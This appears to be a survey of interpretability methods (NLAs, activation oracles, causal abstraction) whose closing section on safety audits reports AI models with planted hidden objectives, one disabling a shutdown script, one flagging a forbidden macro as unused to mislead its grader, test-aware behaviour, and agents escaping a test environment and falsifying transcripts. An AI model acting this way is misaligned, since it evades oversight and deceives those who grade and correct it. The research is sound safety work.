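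The two models could have developed a private code that the reconstructor can decode but human readers can't. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their bullet points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it must depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. Reconstruction got much worse when they removed contradictory claims or cut the text to two or three sentences, but those changes also remove information.

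They also tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as facts about a user that follow from the conversation. Scores on five such tests with three Claude models rose during training, but some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests measure progress during training and do not show that NLAs find anything that simpler methods miss.

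Editing a description tests whether it captures something the model uses. Opus 4.6 continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about a starving rabbit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had done. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the NLA's description of the activation at the line break. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit succeeded about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Replacing the activation outright had no effect in Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan.

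Adding a direction for "mouse" could make the word more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. In another experiment that avoids this problem, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations at a single token, the model gave odd numbers more often. Adding a random direction had less effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description seems to capture a step before the model chose a number. But the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

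Even so, the descriptions contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage does not mention. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them. Claims about general themes were right more often than names and quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to help determine whether a single claim was true. False claims did not become rarer during training.

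These checks work only for claims about the text, because researchers can compare those with the original but can't check claims about what the model is thinking in the same way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may recognise the topic of an activation and infer what a model would probably think next. A plausible description could therefore be a good guess rather than a reading of the activation, and researchers couldn't tell which from the description alone.

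Independent evidence can help show whether a description is right. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions of its activations portrayed the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not. But such cases are the ones where a description led to a finding, so they don't show how often descriptions are right.

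The team that built the method ran all these tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a very similar pair of models. Neuronpedia hosts NLAs for open models and links to code for training new NLAs, so others can run tests too.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" The training examples pair activations with questions whose answers researchers know from the original text. Researchers can ask about the property that interests them, but they have to think of the question first. Training covers only questions with known answers, so the oracle has to generalise from these to questions about a model's hidden reasoning.

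An oracle asked whether a model holds a certain belief may give a plausible answer suggested by the question, without using the activation. An NLA gets no such hint, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a surprising claim in its descriptions. When they trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers caution that their simple training method, which used one narrow set of questions, probably made these problems worse.

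They also tested whether a verbaliser from an NLA is a good starting point for an oracle. It did better than a model that had not been trained to turn activations into text. But a simpler training task, in which the model learns to reproduce the tokens that came before an activation, often worked about as well and took less computing power.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests how well the J-lens and an activation oracle can be used to predict, from activations just before a model's reply, whether the model will output a particular marker. Researchers can check these predictions against the actual output. The study scores them by AUC, the probability that a random case with the marker ranks above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares Anthropic's method of scoring J-lens readouts with one that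 uses a longer word list.

| Prompts | Anthropic's scoring | Longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| BBH | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triggers | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The activation oracle scored 0.56 on WildChat, compared with 0.43 for the same model without oracle training. The J-lens results depend heavily on which words researchers look for, and even the longer word list does no better than chance on the last set of prompts.

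Gurnee and colleagues had reported a higher AUC of 0.853 for detecting whether Opus 4.6 recognised a test, using only the words "fictional" and "simulation". But they used an NLA to determine the correct answers, so their figure measures how well two methods agree, and both could be wrong about the same cases.

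## How to tell whether an explanation is correct

When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from 8 legs to 6. This change would be expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. Causal abstraction turns this reasoning into a general test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's internal state, and changing that part must change the network's output just as changing the variable changes the algorithm's output.

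The test uses interchange interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define these as runs on one input, the base, in which some variables take the values they would have on another input, the source. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm for (a + b) × c that first stores the sum a + b. If the base is (2 + 3) × 4 and the source is (1 + 2) × 3, replacing the stored 5 with 3 gives 3 × 4 = 12. If four neurons in a network hold the sum, copying their activations from the source run into the base run should make the network answer 12 too. An answer of 20 would mean the copied activations made no difference, and 9 would suggest that they hold the final result instead of the sum.

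Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the network and the algorithm agree after such a swap:

IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, Z ← s) = A(b, Z ← s)

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, b is the base input and s is the source input. Z ← s means that the variable Z, or the matching part of the network, takes its value from the source. If the base and the source were always the same input, the score would measure only whether the network and the algorithm give the same answers.

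Geiger and colleagues propose using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. But many patching studies test only whether a state affects the output, whereas in a test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, the algorithm determines in advance which answer each patch should produce.

### Two yes-or-no variables in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a lower price, an upper price and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer yes only if the amount lay between the two prices. It was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and looked for each algorithm's variables inside the model.

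| Algorithm | Variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper price? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Price range | The two prices together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The algorithms predict different answers for the same pair of prompts. Suppose the question in the base prompt is whether 6.00 is between 2.00 and 5.00, and the question in the source prompt is whether 6.00 is between 5.00 and 8.00. If the swapped state records whether the amount is above the lower price, the answer to the base prompt should stay "No", because 6.00 is above the lower price in both prompts. If the swapped state records the price range, the answer should become "Yes", because 6.00 is between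 5.00 and 8.00.

A variable need not line up with individual neurons, so Wu and colleagues searched for suitable directions. They multiplied the activation vector by a rotation matrix R, which describes the same vector along new axes, replaced some of the new coordinates with those from the source, and rotated back:

h′ = R⁻¹ (M ∘ R h_source + (1 − M) ∘ R h_base)

M is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to replace and a 0 for each coordinate to keep, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. For example, let two neurons have the activations (3, 1) on the base and (1, 5) on the source, and let the variable correspond to their sum. The sum and the difference are 4 and 2 for the base, and 6 and −4 for the source. Swapping only the sum gives a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, so the activations become (4, 2). Their sum now matches the source, although neither activation does.

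For Alpaca, R is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with almost 17 million entries. Gradient descent adjusted these entries, and the number of coordinates given to each variable, to make the model's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The researchers then measured accuracy on held-out pairs. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the dimensions. Both boundary checks appeared first around layer 10, soon after the model had read the amount, and later at the final token.

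Wang and Veitch's objection to using edits as evidence of location may also apply here, because the search optimises the swaps to produce the desired answers. Wu and colleagues ran several relevant checks. At one of the best locations, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the accuracy for the two-variable algorithm from 0.83 to 0.53. A rotation learned for prices from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars worked equally well for prices from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. Other rotations kept working when the researchers put unrelated text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", and the best accuracy was 0.83 in both cases.

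They also ran the search on a copy of the network with random weights, which could not do the task. Accuracy on this copy ranged from 0% to 69%, while always guessing the most common answer would score 66%. The search could even find directions that made the random network output "dog" and "give". But on the transfer tests, the random network's score dropped to zero.

These checks make it unlikely that the boundary variables are an artifact of the search. However, the left-boundary score of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can sometimes put the model in a better state. A learned rotation might also perform a small part of the task. A low score does not rule out an algorithm, since the model could represent the algorithm's variables in a way that no rotation can isolate.

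### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and check that the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations researchers can replace without changing its behaviour. They test the claim by making replacements that keep every variable's value and checking that the output stays the same.

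As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the procedure starts at the output and works back through the network, replacing the activation on every connection. If a connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its new activation comes from a random input. If it is part of the proposed mechanism, the random input must also give the relevant variable the same value. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

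In the price task, suppose the amount in a prompt is above the lower price. The state that records this could be replaced with the corresponding state from any other prompt where it is also true, such as one that asks whether 9.10 is between 4.00 and 8.00. If nothing else in the state affects the answer, the answer to the original prompt should not change.

Causal scrubbing tests more of the network than a single interchange intervention, which leaves all other components as they were. It can therefore detect contributions from parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. But it never changes a variable in the algorithm, so it does not test whether the network would respond correctly to a new value. A hypothesis can also pass by being too detailed. If its only variable is the entire prompt, each activation can be replaced only with one from an identical prompt, so nothing changes.

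### A swap that acts through a dormant route

Swapping an internal state can produce the predicted answer even when the model doesn't use that state in its ordinary computation. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion.

Two numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose the first is 1 for prompts about Paris and −1 for prompts about Rome, but no later layer reads it. The second would push the answer towards "France", but it is 0 on all ordinary prompts. The model works out the country somewhere else. Copying the whole state from a Paris prompt, (1, 0), into a Rome prompt, (−1, 0), has no effect, because the second number remains 0. But suppose researchers copy only the component along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The new state is

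h′ = h_Rome + ((h_Paris − h_Rome) · v) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs, and the answer moves towards "France". A search for a direction that changes the answer could easily find this one. Transfer tests like those on Alpaca might not expose the problem, because the two numbers could behave the same way on new prompts. Researchers can look for it by checking whether copying the whole state has the same effect and whether the new values ever occur in ordinary runs.

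According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), Makelov and colleagues found cases in real models where activating a direction perpendicular to the supposed feature produced the same change in behaviour as patching the feature itself.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and that the practical cases arose from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. (Geiger also co-wrote the published version of the original paper.) It is hard to say when a silent route should count as part of a mechanism. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small matter little until researchers remove the name movers, but a description of the circuit that omits the backup heads is incomplete. A swap that activates a silent route shows what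 the network can do, but not how it normally reaches its answer.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The search in Alpaca allowed only rotations, which are linear. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and the days of the week are one example of information that a single direction cannot capture. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible map, they can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

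- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If every input produces a distinct state, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the state and compute the algorithm's variables for that input. After a swap, it can output a state that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The score is then perfect even though the map, rather than the network, computes the algorithm's variables.

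Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can produce such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks as the maps. In their main test, language models had to choose between two names. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, even when the models had random weights. The maps also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

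The scores depended heavily on how flexible the map was. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. This seems to favour linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

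Flexible maps can also hide differences between a network's layers. In a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike (both pairs match or neither does), linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but had trouble in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared, so the results no longer showed which layers held the comparisons in an easily readable form.

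The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it or that it will work on new data. The learned maps for the name task scored poorly when the names in the test set did not appear in the training set. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in such tests. The transfer results for Alpaca are therefore stronger evidence than its headline scores. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address the same problem in probes, and the randomisation tests for heat maps also check whether a result depends on what the network learned.

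### Several algorithms for one network

Even with a simple map between neurons and an algorithm's variables, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. Suppose a network copies three inputs, each 0 or 1, into three neurons and outputs 1 only if the neurons add up to 3. One algorithm for this task checks whether the first two inputs are both 1, then combines the result with the third. Another starts with the last two inputs, then combines the result with the first. If we replace the values of the first two neurons with their values from another input, the output always matches the first algorithm's prediction. Doing the same with the last two neurons always matches the second's. Both algorithms therefore score 100%, even though they compute different intermediate results and the network computes neither of them.

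Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that such ambiguity is a general problem. As Sun and Toneva summarize it, one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. The ambiguity arises whether researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network or start from a circuit and interpret it.

Different explanations that succeed on the same model do not always contradict each other. The two successful algorithms for Alpaca are compatible, since one describes a single boundary check and the other describes both checks. Wu and colleagues say that even a perfect score would identify a correct structure, but perhaps not the only one.

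Sun and Toneva's method may narrow the choice of explanation. It compares networks without naming their algorithms, and counts two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To approximate this, it creates variants of each network by altering components outside the network's circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. It then checks whether the internal representations of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other network's variants. The score is near 1 if the two groups look alike and near 0 if they are easy to tell apart.

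The researchers tested this on six hand-written methods for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On the name task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The comparison method requires researchers to know which components are outside the circuit, so an error there carries over into the comparison.

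### An audit of causal claims

Each of these problems arises when an experiment depends on an assumption that may be false. Lin and Liu checked whether ten interpretability papers stated such assumptions. The papers included the original studies of the name circuit, ACDC, the features of Claude 3 Sonnet and the Alpaca task.

The audit lists three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal routes, the patch does not activate dormant routes, and the output measure reflects the behaviour in question. Sparse autoencoders depend on other assumptions, for example that the dictionary recovers the model's own features. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

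None of the ten papers had a section on its causal assumptions. Six discussed them partly and four not at all. Five used a performance measure, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without saying why it would justify the claim, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, which clearly separated performance from evidence for a causal claim, were critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu recommend that authors say whether a claim is causal, explain what would justify it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe what follows if the assumptions are false.

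The evidence for a field-wide problem is weak because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person rated them. Some ratings are also debatable. For example, the audit lists no test that could have disproved the account of the name circuit, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of attention heads whose removal would show that the circuit was incomplete, and they found some.

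In a follow-up, two people rated 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section in any of them. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether the full text has one. They agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts, because readers cannot judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

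### What a correct explanation should match

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask what kind of explanation the field should aim for. They propose four criteria:

- It explains the neural network itself, not a larger product that combines the network with tools or other software.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to convenient fictions.
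- It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- Some possible observation would show it to be false.

A heat map fails the third criterion because it relates pixels to an output without describing the steps between them. A natural language autoencoder's claim about what a model is thinking may fail the fourth criterion if nobody can say what result would contradict it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. In the network with three inputs, both algorithms give the right outputs, but neither describes the three separate neurons. The explanation that the network copies the inputs and adds them up matches the activations at every step.

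Explanations that meet this stricter standard are usually harder to understand because they are more exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on the purpose, and that a guarantee of safety may need a more precise explanation than a rough attempt at steering. They also admit that the whole project rests on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new inputs.

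Under criteria based on Harding's work, an activation counts as representing a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can be made to misrepresent the property. The "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT meet all three conditions. Probes can read them, changing them alters the predicted moves, and an edit can make the network treat a disc as belonging to the wrong player.

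### Five dimensions of evaluation

These criteria describe what an explanation should be, but not how to score one. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for scoring explanations and recommend reporting the results on all of them, including the unfavourable ones.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
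| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components explain? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance without them, and with only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in their predictions of the model's behaviour |

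Causal validity has three parts. If P is the model's performance on a task and S is a set of components, then

necessity = 1 − P(without S) / P(full model)

sufficiency = P(only S) / P(full model)

Specificity is the size of the effect on the target task divided by the total size of the effects on the target and control tasks. If removing S changes the target score by 3 and two control scores by 1 and 2, its specificity is 3/6, or 0.5.

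One number is not enough to judge an explanation. In the name circuit, the three name movers have a necessity of only 0.05 because the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed, while the whole circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87.

The stability dimension treats a finding much like a statistical estimate, which should come with a margin of error. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to repeat an analysis with several random seeds, report uncertainty and separate robust findings from fragile ones. This would change how researchers present circuits, because a diagram from one run doesn't show how much repeated searches can differ, as those by Bayat Makou and colleagues did. Researchers could show this variation by listing how often each edge recurs.

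Testing whether people understand an explanation is expensive, and people with different training may understand the same explanation differently. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with AI agents, which had to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript, though the tools' readings could still have been accurate.

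Barez and colleagues note that thresholds for success can be arbitrary and that a method may do well on one task and badly on another. They do not claim that their measures are the only correct ones. Scores on all five dimensions cannot rule out a rival explanation that nobody has thought to test.

### The nine cases compared

For each of the nine cases from the preceding sections, the table lists the test that most strongly supports the explanation, followed by an important failure or gap.

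| Case | Unit of explanation | Kind of evidence | Strongest test passed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps for an image classifier | Pixel or patch | Gradients, or outputs on altered images | Some methods' maps change when the weights become random | Scores often fail to predict the effect of changing a feature |
| Othello-GPT | Direction for the state of a square | Probes and edits | Edits produce the right moves, even on impossible boards | Late in a game, the network often finds legal moves before the full board is readable |
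| Facts in GPT-2 XL | State at one layer and token | Causal tracing | Restoring a state brings back part of the answer | Tracing does not show which layer is best to edit |
| Choosing between two names | Attention head | Path patching and ablation | Reversing two internal signals makes the model prefer the wrong name | Removing certain sets of heads shows that the circuit is incomplete |
| Modular addition | Wave of one frequency | Weights, activations and ablation | Five frequencies are enough for every possible input | Networks of similar size can resist full explanation |
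| Features of Claude 3 Sonnet | Dictionary entry | Activating texts, steering and ablation | Steering has effects that fit the labels | Partly random dictionaries do almost as well on several tests |
| From Dallas to Austin | Group of transcoder features | Attribution graph and interventions | Replacing Texas with California gives Sacramento | The graph does not explain where attention heads look |
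| Single neurons | Neuron, or one side of it | Activating inputs, connections and ablation | About 200 neurons reproduce a choice of verb | The circuit has too many connections to read |
| Activations in words | Token or sentence | Jacobian lens, autoencoders and edits | Replacing an intermediate number changes the answer to match | Sentence descriptions contain invented details |

The best evidence comes from changing the network's internal state and observing its output, in every case except the heat maps. Probes and descriptions of what activates a feature or neuron mainly help researchers decide what to test.

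Some of these interventions tested their explanations more strictly than others. In the experiments on Othello, the two names, Dallas and the intermediate numbers, the explanation implied a specific new answer, and the model gave it. These tests come closest to interchange interventions, although some used unnaturally strong activations. Restoring an answer in GPT-2 XL or preserving a choice of verb shows that certain components carry enough information to produce that output, but many algorithms could produce the same result.

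The cases also differ in how many inputs the evidence covers. Researchers checked every possible input for modular addition, but in a small network that performs only that task. The Dallas graph describes one prompt, and the replacements for Texas test only a handful of alternatives. The swaps with the Jacobian lens covered 50 two-step questions.

The units also differ in where they come from. Attention heads and neurons are parts of the network, so researchers can be wrong about what these units do but not about whether they exist. Dictionary features also depend on how an auxiliary network was trained, and the directions in Othello-GPT depend on the labels that researchers gave their probes.

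Few of the studies tested rival algorithms against each other. Wu and colleagues did so with Alpaca, and Zhong and colleagues did so for modular addition, comparing the pizza formula with the clock formula. The clock formula fitted their pizza network less well, but it still explained 75% of the variance, which might have looked like a success if they had not tested a rival.

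## What interpretability contributes to judging a model's safety

Developers deciding whether to release a model need to know whether it has harmful tendencies that don't show in its answers. Researchers test whether interpretability can reveal such tendencies through auditing games, in which they plant one in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

### A model trained to please its scorer

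Companies often train a language model using a reward model, a separate network that scores the language model's answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of its training. The model first read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a preference against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when answering users and to conceal that it was doing so.

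Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This result doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Later work by Bricken and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the human teams with AI agents, which could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the documents about the Oxford study.

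Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with tools trained only on generic text. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original game. The auditor won if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time when they could read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into sentences. Without NLAs, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

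In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, received one containing chocolate, and then read descriptions of the activations behind the answer. Some of these descriptions referred to the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this behavior to the model's others.

Several details make the NLA result less impressive than the comparison suggests:

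- The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already held some knowledge of the invented study.
- The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not their common cause.
- They had extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.
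- When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented study, they often found it almost immediately, and NLAs gave no further benefit.

### Internal tools against clever questions

A test that uses only one model with one planted objective is narrow. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training a model not to confess. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

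The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with chat alone and with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings that the audited model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
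| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools prompt the model in ways that can bring out behaviour an ordinary chat might not reveal, and they don't use its activations. For example, when the models that praise Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's side of a conversation, they revealed this behaviour by inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

The benefit of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five internal tools. On models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by three to four percentage points.

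Part of the problem was that the agent used good evidence poorly. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Steering models towards honesty hindered the agent, because the steered models often produced false confessions that it then pursued. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

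In some cases the internal tools made a large difference. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

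On average, a varied set of prompts finds planted behaviours better than current internal tools do. This may change, because unusual prompts expose the planted behaviours of the models in AuditBench, and prompting would be less useful on a model that concealed its behaviour more consistently. Internal evidence could be more valuable for such a model, provided the internal tools worked on it.

Reading what a model writes can also be enough in investigations of real models. Nanda's team describes Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabling a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining its internals.

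### Unspoken awareness of a test

Tests before release rely on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a steering direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

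Nanda and his co-authors consider this an exemplary use of activations, but they also raise a confound. The direction might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that the model would not otherwise show. They don't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5. One way to check would be to subtract the same direction in situations the model doesn't think are tests. If misbehaviour rose there too, the subtraction would be doing more than removing the model's awareness of being tested.

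During the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again steered the model away from awareness of being tested, and also used NLAs to look for this awareness. In one transcript of the test in which an assistant facing shutdown can blackmail the engineer responsible, Opus 4.6 declined to do so. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA described its activations as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

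Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then applied NLAs to 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if any of the descriptions clearly referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts counted this way was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic gives a rate of 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and the rate was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was below 1% in conversations from ordinary users of claude.ai.

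Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, although some of these changes were within the noise.

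These checks support comparisons between tests but not the percentages themselves, which would change with a different number of tokens per transcript. On the blackmail test, the NLA even detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model expressed it. The descriptions also warrant caution. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed activations almost as well when its initial training used implausible statements, yet 99.3% of the statements it then produced were implausible.

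Internal evidence has also helped explain particular incidents. During the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found that the model had used a macro although the task forbade it, and had then set a variable in its code to indicate that it had used none. According to the NLA descriptions, this was a way to mislead the grader.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, so the evidence is stronger here than in the macro case. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

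### When the written reasoning is not enough

Internal evidence is more important for newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Investigators of a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026 had to rely on such writing. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the reports on the incident. Staff from the evaluator METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small successful changes in roughly 7% of those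 it evaluated.

Neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own report contains the word "interpretability", and METR could not query the main model involved. But this doesn't show that interpretability tools would have prevented the breach. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. Henry also accepts that methods for analyzing a model's internals over such long episodes are still at an early stage.

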